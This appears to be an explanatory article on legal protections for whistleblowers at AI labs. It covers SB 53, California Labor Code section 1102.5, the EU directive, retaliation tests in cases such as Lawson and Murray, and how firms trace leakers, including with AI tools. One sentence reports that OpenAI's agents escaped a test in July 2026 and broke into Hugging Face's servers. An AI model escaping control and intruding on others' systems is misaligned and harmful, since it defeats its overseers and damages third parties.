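Companies don't have to agree to the letter's demands, but federal law already protects some disclosures of trade secrets. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), a person is immune from liability under federal and state trade secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court document filed under seal. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity as employees.

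The immunity covers only disclosures made in confidence to an official or an attorney about a suspected violation of law, so it doesn't cover telling a journalist or reporting a lawful danger. It also doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get the document. It protects people only from liability under trade secret law. A company may still try to dismiss an employee over the disclosure, and she would need another law to stop it.

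The immunity is still useful because it covers disclosures to attorneys. An employee who isn't sure whether the company has broken the law can show the document to her own lawyer, as long as she does so in confidence and to find out whether it has. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements or refer employees to a policy that explains it. If they don't, they can't recover extra damages or legal fees when they sue an employee who never received the notice.

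Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions and collective action, protects most private-sector employees who act together over their pay or working conditions, even if they have no union. It doesn't cover independent contractors or supervisors, which leaves out many research managers. Unusually, it can protect employees who speak to the press.

If three engineers tell a reporter that launch deadlines force them to work through the night, section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act probably protects them. If they tell the reporter that the new model could help someone build a biological weapon, it probably doesn't, because that warning is about public safety rather than their working conditions. Complaints about exit agreements are closer to the law's purpose, so part of the Right to Warn letter might have been protected. But section 7 doesn't give employees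 a general right to disclose trade secrets.

### California's general whistleblower law

OpenAI, Anthropic and many Google DeepMind researchers are in California, where the general whistleblower law is *Section 1102.5* of the Labor Code (2024). It protects an employee who gives information to a public agency (including the police), to anyone with authority over her, or to a colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information reveals a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local rule. The law also protects testimony before a public body holding an inquiry.

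The protection applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job. It also applies if the employer punishes her because it believes she has made a report or might make one. A company that searches for whoever called the attorney general and fires the wrong person has still broken the law.

Section 1102.5 doesn't apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. If an employee reports a crime to the attorney general and attaches a document that explains a training method, the federal immunity should protect her from a trade secret lawsuit, but the company could argue that California law still lets it fire her for disclosing the method. She would be safer describing the crime without the method.

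### Catastrophic risks and SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, added rules for "frontier developers", AI companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

SB 53's own protection against retaliation applies to "covered employees", the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a theft of model weights that leads to injury or property loss, and a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, points out that the definition could include everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. The courts may have to decide. The definition probably excludes contractors, though labs often hire them to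 test models for dangerous behaviour.

A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But the risk must be very large. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

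- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

LawAI objects that a threat to 49 people would apparently not be enough, whereas New York's law covers significant harm to a single person. A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't count either, however large. The high threshold may also discourage reporting, since a researcher who sees a model behave strangely can rarely estimate how many people it might kill. The law requires reasonable cause rather than proof, but she would still have to persuade a court that she had it.

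SB 53's duties for companies may help employees more than its definition of catastrophe does. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Breaching any of these duties violates state law, so any employee can report it under section 1102.5, even if she is not a "covered employee" under SB 53. Reporting a broken safety promise can therefore now be protected, if the company made the promise in its framework.

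Under SB 53, covered employees may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. LawAI notes that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, and that the law doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when the danger is imminent. The law gives evaluators no protection of their own, so it wouldn't stop a lab from ending METR's access if METR reported the lab to the attorney general.

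SB 53 has no trade secret exclusion like the one in section 1102.5. Instead, it exempts employees' reports from public records requests and requires the attorney general to consider the risk to trade secrets before passing reports on. A covered employee who has to explain a technical detail to make her point may therefore be better off relying on SB 53.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates on its investigation to the person who made the report. Every quarter, it must share reports with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law for protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell employees about their rights.

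An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but she needs reasonable cause to have a claim if the company retaliates. LawAI points out that someone with a sincere but poorly supported concern could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if her employer punished her. The law also doesn't explicitly forbid companies to look for the author of an anonymous report, though OpenAI's policy does for its Integrity Line. But if a lab opened its channel only to a small safety team, managers might guess who wrote a report without investigating.

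### The European rules

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more kinds of people than California law, including contractors, shareholders, former staff and job applicants. Member states implement it through their own laws. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the directive to people who report violations of the act. Under the act's timetable, that article took effect on August 2, 2026.

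A disclosure must still concern a suspected infringement, so a danger alone isn't enough. But the AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Many dangers a lab employee might notice could therefore also involve infringements.

An employee may report inside the company or go directly to a public authority. She may also go public if an authority she reported to has taken no appropriate action, normally within three months, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. The same applies if she reasonably believes that an authority would probably not deal with the problem or that reporting to it would expose her to retaliation. She may reveal a trade secret if she reasonably believes this is necessary to expose the infringement.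 These rules on going public are close to the last resort that the Right to Warn signatories wanted, except that a court can check whether the conditions were met.

The European rules help an engineer in Dublin much more than one in San Francisco. Section 1102.5 covers violations of American law, so a report that the company has broken only the AI Act wouldn't qualify. The federal trade secret immunity covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, presumably American ones. A Californian who sent a training method to regulators in Brussels could face a trade secret claim at home for a disclosure that European law encourages.

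### The federal bill

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on May 15, 2025, with co-sponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to its labour committee. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring that the danger threaten a minimum number of deaths. As introduced, it would also cover reports of security lapses that could let a foreign entity acquire AI technology. Employees could report to their managers, federal agencies or members of Congress.

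In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. SB 53 would have protected an engineer who warned a federal agency of this danger in June only if she had reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe, such as more than $1 billion in damage. The bill would instead require only a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. A discussion draft from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, contains a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. None of these proposals had become law by August 20, 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues published their article. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early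 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

Even if the bill passed as introduced, it wouldn't protect disclosures to the public. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by AIWI and CARMA, two groups that work on AI whistleblowing and AI risk, proposes protecting them when reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. That would bring the American rule close to the European one.

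### Recipients compared

The table applies only where the speaker and the subject qualify under each law. "Working conditions" means employees acting together over their own pay or conditions. The trade secret column covers immunity from lawsuits, and the other columns cover protection from punishment or interference by the employer.

| Recipient | SEC Rule 21F-17 | Trade secret immunity | NLRA section 7 | California section 1102.5 | SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill, as introduced |
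|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | No | No | Working conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes, through internal channels | Yes |
| Board | No | No | Working conditions | Probably | Probably | Yes, through internal channels | Probably |
| Regulator | SEC only | Yes, US officials | Working conditions | Yes | Attorney general or federal authority | Yes, designated authorities | Yes |
| Congress | No | Probably | Working conditions | Yes, for an official inquiry; otherwise unclear | Unclear | No | Yes |
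| Outside evaluator | No | No | Rarely | No | No | Generally no | No |
| Journalist | No | No | Working conditions | No | No | Last resort or emergency | No |

The table doesn't include an employee's own lawyer, but a confidential conversation with one is often the safest first step, because the trade secret immunity covers it. In the table, "outside evaluator" means a private organisation like METR. The US government has its own evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Department of Commerce. Sending it a report would probably count as telling a federal agency.

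### A memo to the board about weak security

Suppose a security engineer at OpenAI writes to two directors in December 2026 to warn that too many people can copy the company's model weights. She qualifies as a speaker under section 1102.5 because she is an employee, and her security work may also make her a covered employee under SB 53. The directors probably qualify as recipients because the board oversees everyone who manages her. The company could argue that a single director has no personal authority over her, so writing to the full board would be safer.

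How the engineer words her report could decide whether its subject is protected. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they secure unreleased model weights, and to follow it. If OpenAI promised in its framework to limit access to a small group and she reports that hundreds of people have it, she is reporting a suspected violation of state law. If she writes only that a determined foreign government could gain access to the weights, she may be describing a weakness that the company never promised to fix.

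She could then try to argue that the risk was catastrophic. A memo explaining how thieves could use the stolen model to get expert help with a biological weapon would come much closer to the legal definition than one warning that OpenAI might lose its lead over Chinese companies. The federal bill would make her case easier, since it covers security lapses that foreign entities could exploit, whatever the company has promised.

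Aschenbrenner sent his security memo to board members in 2023, before SB 53 existed. California's general whistleblower law would have protected it only if he had reasonable cause to believe that the poor security broke a law, for example because OpenAI had misled investors about it. So even if everything he says is true, the official warning he received for going to the board may have been lawful.

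### A redacted document sent to a safety researcher

Suppose a researcher employed at a lab removes the sensitive details from an internal document about safety planning and sends it to a friend at an independent research group. None of the American laws in the table is likely to protect her, even if the document reveals a violation of SB 53, because the friend isn't her manager, an official or a lawyer. European law wouldn't help much either, because her private message is neither a report to an authority nor a disclosure to the public.

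If she has removed every trade secret, the company can't sue her under trade secret law, whoever receives the document. It may be able to sue her for breach of contract if the remaining text is confidential, and it can probably dismiss her. Redaction makes the disclosure less harmful, but the law still doesn't protect disclosure to the friend.

Permission from the company would help her more. If the company has authorised her to send such documents to the group, she hasn't leaked anything. But the company can define that permission narrowly, withdraw it or later dispute what it covered. In late September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies committed to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to Koch and two co-authors. Such a promise gives an employee no legal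 right to talk to the evaluator.

Koch's article also reports that Mikita Balesni, one of the three people OpenAI dismissed days later, says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations." Even if that was the whole reason, the laws in the table probably wouldn't have protected those conversations. Tomek Korbak has a similar problem, because Section 1102.5 covers disclosures made as part of an employee's job only if they go to a recipient on its list, and METR isn't on it.

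The researcher in the example could get more protection by sending her document to California's attorney general, if it reveals a suspected violation. She could also ask a lawyer first. But the law gives her no protected way to get the friend's technical opinion before she accuses anyone, even though an expert's advice might prevent a mistaken report.

If she had already told her manager about the violation, that report was probably a protected disclosure, and sending the document to her friend afterwards doesn't remove the protection. She is probably also protected if the company fires her because it fears she will go to the attorney general next. The company may punish her for the unauthorised email but not for the report to her manager. If it dismisses her after learning of both, a court has to decide which was the reason.

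## Retaliation and pretext: how a true motive is established

In California, an employee who did leak something can still win a retaliation case. She has to show that a protected disclosure helped cause her dismissal. The company must then prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. Some American courts use an older test, in which they look for a single true reason for the dismissal, and that test is much less favorable to an employee who broke a rule.

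### Leak, pretext or both

Suppose a researcher tells her manager in May that the company has broken its published safety framework. In June she emails an internal document to a friend at another organisation, and in July the company fires her for the email.

The company may have fired her only because of the email. Perhaps the manager welcomed her complaint, and the company has fired everyone it has caught sending such documents outside. In that case, the dismissal is not retaliation, even though it followed a complaint.

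The email may instead be a pretext, a stated reason that hides the real one. Perhaps her managers wanted her gone after the complaint, went looking for a breach and found the email. A pretext can be true. She did send the document, but on this account the company wouldn't have cared if she hadn't complained in May.

The email and the complaint may also both have played a part. In that case, the company would have only warned another employee for the email and would have tolerated the complaint on its own, but it punished her more harshly because of the two together. This may be the most common situation at AI labs, though nobody has counted. An employee who is worried enough to complain is also more likely than most to take the problem outside the company when nothing happens, and a manager who is tired of the employee's complaints has less reason to be lenient.

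Mixed motives are also the hardest to judge, because the company and the employee can both be telling the truth. For example, Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that the three people OpenAI dismissed that autumn say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

### The search for a single reason

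The older test comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a 1973 US Supreme Court case about job discrimination. Courts use it when an employee has only circumstantial evidence of the employer's motive. The employee first shows that she did something the law protects, that the employer then punished her, and that the two were linked. The employer then has to produce some evidence of a lawful reason for the punishment, but doesn't have to prove it. Finally, the employee has to prove that this reason is a pretext.

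Wallen Lawson lost at that last step. He looked after the paint company PPG's products in Lowe's home improvement stores. According to Lawson, his supervisor, Clarence Moore, ordered him in 2017 to tint slow-selling paint to colours no customer had asked for. Lowe's would then have to sell the paint at a deep discount, and PPG could avoid buying it back. Lawson complained twice to PPG's ethics hotline anonymously and told Moore he would not take part. PPG eventually told Moore to stop but left him in charge of Lawson, who was missing sales targets and getting poor ratings on store visits that Moore attended. Some months later, Moore and Moore's boss recommended firing Lawson, and PPG did.

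A federal judge applied the *McDonnell Douglas* test and rejected Lawson's claim without a trial because he hadn't shown that his employer's stated reason for firing him, poor performance, was a pretext. But Lawson could have missed his targets and still lost his job partly because he complained. The test handles that possibility badly because, as Justice Leondra Kruger explained in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), it dates from a time when the law generally presumed an employer had one reason, either lawful or unlawful.

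### California's two steps

Kruger was writing for the California Supreme Court, after a federal appeals court asked it which test to use. California had adopted a different test in 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, but some courts kept using *McDonnell Douglas*. The justices unanimously told them to stop using it in cases under section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law. They didn't decide whether PPG had retaliated against Lawson.

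Under section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, the employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (that is, more likely than not) that retaliation for a protected disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. She doesn't need to prove pretext, because she can succeed even if the company also had a genuine, lawful reason.

The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for "legitimate, independent reasons" if she had made no disclosure. That means showing it is highly probable. Courts don't set a percentage, but jurors who thought it 65 per cent likely that the company would have fired her anyway should probably find for her.

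The company also has to show what it would have done, which can differ from what its rules allowed. Many companies could dismiss an employee for emailing a planning document to a friend. If the company in the earlier example has always responded to such emails with a reminder, its written policy won't help it much.

PPG objected that the test would let too many weak claims go to trial. Kruger answered that employers can still raise their defence before a trial, and that any complaint about the low bar for employees should go to the Legislature, which had set it.

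### Does the employer have to be hostile?

The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 has a nearly identical test for people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) concerned Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, who had to certify that his reports on mortgage-backed securities were independent. Murray told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant the reports. The supervisor told him not to alienate the desk and eventually recommended removing him, despite having recently given him a strong review, and UBS fired him.

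A jury found for Murray. UBS said he had produced no evidence that his supervisor felt animosity towards him, and an appeals court ordered a new trial because the jurors hadn't been asked about retaliatory intent. In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with the appeals court. An employee must prove that the report contributed to the dismissal, but doesn't have to prove retaliatory intent. If the employee proves this, the question is whether the employer would have done the same to an otherwise identical employee who had reported nothing.

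Under the Supreme Court's reading of Sarbanes-Oxley, a manager can admire a researcher and still retaliate against her. One of OpenAI's research leaders praised the three people the company dismissed in autumn 2026, which is some evidence against a grudge, but the lack of a grudge wouldn't be a defence.

California law is less clear on this point. Two years before the *Murray* decision, Kruger wrote that section 1102.6 does require proof of "retaliatory intent". If she meant that the employer must have punished an employee for making a report, the two laws largely agree, but the employee has to prove more under California law if she meant ill will.

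### How much must the disclosure contribute?

Murray's case then went back to the appeals court, which again threw out the verdict and his $903,300 award. In the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of the three judges objected that the trial judge had defined a contributing factor as anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. They gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before it fires a whistleblower. Her report has affected how the company dismisses her, but it may have played no part in the decision to dismiss her. The majority held that the report must actually help cause the dismissal.

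SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time on November 24, 2025, more than thirteen years after UBS fired Murray. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), Murray had argued that the new definition would stop employees from relying on close timing and on the employer's knowledge of their reports. That probably overstates the effect. The Second Circuit noted that federal government employees can meet their own version of the test by showing only that an official knew of the report and acted within a reasonable time. In that court, those two facts are not automatically enough for employees suing under Sarbanes-Oxley, but a jury could presumably still weigh them with the rest of the evidence.

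The Second Circuit covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, so its ruling doesn't bind courts in California. Kruger quoted the broader definition with apparent approval in Lawson's case.

### Punishment within 90 days

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) also created a presumption in the employee's favour when an employer punishes her within 90 days of certain protected acts. If she complains on March 1 and the company dismisses her on May 15, the court starts by assuming her retaliation claim is right. The company can rebut that presumption, for example with evidence that it had already decided in February to dismiss her. Equal Rights Advocates, a legal advocacy group, explains that the state's Labor Commissioner previously couldn't pursue many claims because workers found it so hard to show the employer's motive.

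The presumption less clearly helps someone who reports a safety violation at an AI lab. The Legislature didn't put it in section 1102.5, although the same bill amended that section to award employees a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* (2023) ties the presumption to the state's Equal Pay Act and to section 98.6, which mainly protects people who assert their rights as workers. But section 98.6 also covers conduct described in the Labor Code chapter that contains section 1102.5, so on a plain reading, a whistleblower can use the presumption if she sues under section 98.6. A company might answer that the Legislature would have put the presumption in the whistleblower law itself if it had wanted whistleblowers to use it.

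The three people OpenAI dismissed around the end of September 2026 had all posted about AI risk that month. Those posts wouldn't start the 90-day period, because a post on X isn't a protected disclosure under section 1102.5. If one of them had told a manager after early July that OpenAI was breaking the law, that report probably would have started it.

### Evidence of motive

Managers seldom write down that they are punishing someone for a complaint, so employees usually have to prove it from the circumstances. A dismissal a week after a complaint is more suspicious than one a year later, provided that someone involved in the decision knew about the complaint. In Murray's trial, the jurors asked whether "UBS" meant the person who made the final decision or everyone who had contributed to it. The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew of his complaint had affected the decision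 because of it. This could matter at a lab, where the human resources officer who signs a dismissal letter may not know about a safety memo that the executive behind the dismissal has read.

Timing is weaker evidence in leak cases than in most others. An employee who complains, gets no answer and then leaks will lose her job soon after the complaint even if the leak is the only reason. If the company was already looking for a leaker before an employee complained, her complaint didn't start the investigation, though it may have made the punishment harsher.

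A company is also hard to believe if it keeps changing its explanation, for example by saying first that an employee leaked a document, then that she was rude to colleagues, and later that it no longer needed her role. But a broader reason given later was not necessarily invented later. OpenAI's "breach of trust" charge against the three researchers came a week after its first statement, but Tomek Korbak himself says the company gave him that reason when it dismissed him.

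Courts also look at whether the company followed its usual procedure. Korbak says OpenAI never gave him a written reason. That is useful evidence only if OpenAI normally gives one. If it usually warns people and hears their side first, skipping those steps for a critic would count against it. But a company that fears an ongoing leak has good reason to cut off someone's access immediately.

Remarks by the people who made the decision can be stronger evidence of motive than any of this. If a vice-president writes that a researcher "has been a problem since she went to the board", a jury hardly needs to infer the motive. A joke by a colleague who had no say in the dismissal is very weak evidence. If, as Mikita Balesni says, a decision-maker told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, that is strong evidence of why he lost his job, even though the law probably didn't protect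 those conversations.

The best evidence often comes from comparators, people who did the same thing but had not complained. If five researchers sent planning documents to outsiders, their managers knew, and only the one who had complained was fired, sending the documents probably wasn't the whole reason. For the comparison to be fair, the documents should be about equally sensitive, and it matters whether the fired researcher had earlier warnings or lied to the investigators.

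Comparators can also hide retaliation. If a company searched only the files of the employee who complained, it could truthfully say that it has dismissed everyone it caught.

When evidence is missing, the outcome can depend on which side has the burden of proof. Nobody can read the Signal messages that the OpenAI researchers' phones deleted. If the researchers could show that a protected report contributed to their dismissals, OpenAI couldn't win by arguing that the messages might have contained secrets. It would need other evidence of a leak, or proof that it would have dismissed anyone who discussed company business in disappearing messages.

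### Aschenbrenner's claim under the California test

Assume for the sake of argument that Leopold Aschenbrenner's whole account of his dismissal in April 2024 is true, although OpenAI disputes it.

He could then make a strong case that his security memo contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI objected to the planning document he had sent to outside researchers, and told him it was firing him rather than warning him again because human resources had already warned him for sending the memo to the board. Without the memo, he wouldn't have received that earlier warning and, by the company's own explanation, wouldn't have been fired. This meets even the Second Circuit's stricter definition of a contributing factor. He wouldn't have to show that OpenAI's objection to the document was insincere.

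OpenAI could reply that months had passed and that it had promoted him in the meantime. The promotion suggests that his managers weren't simply waiting for an excuse. OpenAI could also say that the people who dismissed him treated the warning on his record like any other. That argument is stronger, because California requires retaliatory intent. A court would have to find out who made the decision and what they knew about the memo. But if the warning was itself retaliation, OpenAI would be relying on an unlawful punishment to justify the dismissal.

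The 90-day presumption wouldn't help Aschenbrenner. He sent the memo in 2023, more than 90 days before he was fired in April 2024. Human resources may well have warned him within 90 days of the memo, but the presumption didn't take effect until January 2024.

If he proved that the memo contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for the planning document, his incomplete answers to investigators or the way he had engaged on policy. That argument would contradict what he says the company told him at the time.

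OpenAI's best defense would be comparators, meaning employees it dismissed for similar conduct who had not raised objections. It dismissed Pavel Izmailov at about the same time, also over an alleged leak. If Izmailov had never raised an objection or received a warning, and had shared something no more sensitive than Aschenbrenner's document, his dismissal would support the claim that OpenAI fired people for such leaks regardless of their opinions. The comparison would be useless if he had shared something far more serious. OpenAI could also try to show that it dismisses anyone who is evasive in an investigation, but it would need examples of such dismissals.

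The company might also invoke section 1102.5's trade secret exclusion, but that defence looks weak if the only confidential part of the document was one line about AGI timelines.

The weakest point in Aschenbrenner's claim is whether the memo was protected. Section 1102.5 protects a report only if the employee suspected a violation of the law, and the memo warned of a danger. In 2023, apparently no law specifically required an AI lab to guard its model weights. He would have to connect the memo to some other law, such as the ban on misleading investors, using facts he knew when he wrote to the board.

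He might argue instead that OpenAI feared he would go to the government, since he says its lawyer asked him whether the government should be involved in AGI. The law also protects an employee whose employer fears a future report, but only if that report would concern a suspected violation.

So Aschenbrenner could prove that OpenAI fired him for going to the board and still lose.

### Ryan Beiermeister and "adult mode"

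A company can also dismiss a critic without accusing her of a leak. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, in early January 2026 after a leave of absence, according to The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*. She had opposed "adult mode", a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT that Sam Altman had announced in October 2025. OpenAI told her the dismissal was related to sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

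OpenAI said Beiermeister had made valuable contributions and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* called the affair "shady". So far, though, the public evidence of retaliation is mainly that she objected to a product and then lost her job, which doesn't rule out that she also treated a colleague badly.

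Her legal position would depend on what she said about the launch. If she told her managers that adult mode would break a particular law by exposing children to sexual material, she may have made a protected disclosure. If she said only that it would be bad for users, section 1102.5 probably wouldn't stop OpenAI from firing her for saying so, even if the discrimination charge was a pretext.

Knowing when the discrimination complaint arose and who made it would help most in judging the motive. A complaint that the colleague made before Beiermeister objected to adult mode would be hard to explain as retaliation. One that surfaced afterwards, at the prompting of an executive who wanted the launch to go ahead, would support her. It would also help to know how OpenAI treated other executives accused of discrimination. Gizmodo adds that an OpenAI advisory council on well-being and AI had also asked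 the company to reconsider the launch, but the council's members aren't good comparators unless OpenAI had a discrimination complaint against one of them too.

Beiermeister doesn't appear to have sued, so no court has examined the evidence. OpenAI has a legitimate reason not to publish it, because the colleague is entitled to some privacy.

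## How companies search for a leaker, and the effect on other staff

Most methods of tracing a leak show who could have disclosed the information, but few show who did, and hardly any show why. OpenAI reportedly speeds up its searches with a version of ChatGPT that can read employees' messages. California law limits what a company may ask to see on an employee's own phone, but the company can still fire an employee who refuses a lawful request. Research on other workplaces and on people who know they may be watched suggests that fear of punishment also silences people who have leaked nothing, though the evidence from AI labs themselves is mostly testimony.

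### Logs, marked copies and interviews

An access log records which account opened which file, and when. If a newspaper quotes a confidential memo, investigators can list every account that opened it beforehand. The list doesn't show who was using each account. Door records have a similar limit, and Google's showed Linwei Ding at work when a colleague was scanning his badge for him. An access log also doesn't show why someone opened a file. Jasmine Wang says she opened an executive's email by mistake, and the log entry would look the same if she had opened it on purpose.

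When several documents leak, investigators can narrow the list of suspects by checking who opened all of them. Suppose 400 people opened each of three leaked documents but only twelve opened all three. Those twelve will tend to be people who work across many projects, such as safety reviewers, lawyers and executives' assistants. They will attract suspicion even if a different person leaked each document.

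A company can mark copies of a document by giving each recipient a slightly different version of the text. Elon Musk has described an email at Tesla that looked identical to everyone but had either one or two spaces between sentences, in a different pattern for each person. Ten gaps are enough to distinguish 1,024 recipients. If a newspaper prints the text exactly, the company can tell whose copy it came from. But that person may not be the leaker, because they may have forwarded the email to a colleague or left it on a printer. A careful reporter will also paraphrase the text, which removes the pattern. The method involves only the people who received the document and doesn't require reading their private messages.

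A review of work accounts can produce much stronger evidence, such as an email to the recipient with the secret attached. It also exposes everyone who wrote to the employee and much that has nothing to do with the leak, which may include a complaint to a regulator or a message calling the chief executive dishonest. If investigators pass a protected complaint on to managers, the managers can no longer say they didn't know about it when they dismissed the employee.

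Interviews can lead to a confession or rule someone out. They can also mislead, since a thief may have a plausible story, as Ding did, and an honest employee may have forgotten what she did months ago. Investigators need to interview only a few people, but colleagues will hear what they asked about. If they ask for opinions on safety or loyalty, other employees may conclude that the company considers those opinions suspicious.

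### Searching messages with AI

In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI was using AI to look for leakers. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team gives a news article's text to a customised ChatGPT that has access to internal documents and employees' email and Slack messages. The tool suggests files or channels that contained the published information and shows who had access to them. Ben's Bites' *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT* describes this as cross-referencing articles with access logs.

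Both accounts rely on one unnamed person who spoke to The Information. The Decoder says it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. It speculates that the tool might be based on an internal AI agent that OpenAI's engineers had recently presented, which can draw on Slack messages and documents. The report is plausible, since current models can easily do this work and OpenAI has openly used its models in another security investigation, into the recording device in its office. However, this doesn't confirm that the leak-tracing tool exists or works as described.

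If it does, the tool produces only leads, because an employee who had access to a file and discussed it on Slack may have told nobody outside the company. The tool would also miss a secret that someone shared only in conversation.

The tool would also be much cheaper than human investigators. A company that had to pay people to read thousands of employees' messages would do so only after a serious leak, but it could use a model to search them after every unwelcome article. An article about poor safety testing will resemble the messages of employees who have complained about the testing, so a search for similar text could put those critics near the top of the list, even if the source never complained in writing. How often such screening flags innocent people depends on its error rate and on how rare leakers are.

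Using AI to search for a leaker could also undermine promises of anonymity. OpenAI's policy forbids staff to try to identify people who use its Integrity Line, but an employee may have drafted her anonymous report in a work document. A tool searching for the source of a news story on the same subject could find that draft, even if nobody was trying to identify her. The company could reduce this risk by excluding reports and their drafts from the search, but it would first have to recognise the drafts.

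### Tighter secrecy at OpenAI

Companies also try to prevent leaks by sharing information with fewer people. In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had tightened its internal security. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes a system OpenAI used for projects, called "tenting", in which only people formally admitted to a project may see information about it. The company had also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas, taken some systems off outside networks, and blocked internet connections by default. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* adds that OpenAI was vetting staff more closely.

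The best-known example of tenting, OpenAI's work on its o1 reasoning model in 2024, predates the report. Only people cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office, according to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. The restrictions began that summer and became stricter after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI alleged was trained partly on ChatGPT's outputs. The accounts agree, but they all rely on the Financial Times's unnamed sources.

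The stated reason for tenting was to prevent theft by rivals. Tenting would do little against the copying OpenAI accused DeepSeek of, because anyone with an account can collect a public model's outputs. It is more useful against employees who want to take a method or who talk too much.

Tenting also makes leaks easier to trace. If 30 people are admitted to a project, investigators have only those 30 to consider, and each of them knows they would be a suspect. This spares most of the company from suspicion, but an employee on a small project may feel unable to describe a safety problem to anyone, since even a vague account would point to her group. One person told the Financial Times that early on, "You either had everything or nothing." The company later began admitting people to particular parts of a project, which would have made it easier for a safety tester, for example, to see what she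 needed.

### Meta's dismissals

In early 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI models, dismissed about twenty people for leaking. The Verge broke the story on February 27 (Roush, 2025, *Facebook parent fires 20 for leaking information*). Meta confirmed the number and the reason in a statement to Quartz, saying that the dismissals followed an investigation, that it expected more dismissals, and that its rules forbid leaking internal information "no matter the intent". It didn't disclose what the employees had leaked or to whom.

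The dismissals followed a rise in press reports about internal meetings and product plans. In January, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had complained to staff that everything he said leaked. Chief information security officer Guy Rosen then warned in a memo that leakers could lose their jobs. *Meta said it would fire staff who leaked company intel* (Pringle, 2025) reported that someone soon gave the memo to The Verge.

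Nothing public connects Meta's dismissals of leakers to an objection about AI safety. They show that a large technology company will fire people over leaks even when no such dispute is visible, which makes it more believable that OpenAI would too. The leakers may still have had other objections. Meta was loosening its rules on online speech and cutting back its diversity programmes at the time, and some employees were protesting. A rule that ignores intent is at least consistent, and it spares investigators from judging whether someone leaked out of malice, vanity or conscience. But an employee who leaked for a good reason gets no credit for it.

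### Personal phones under California law

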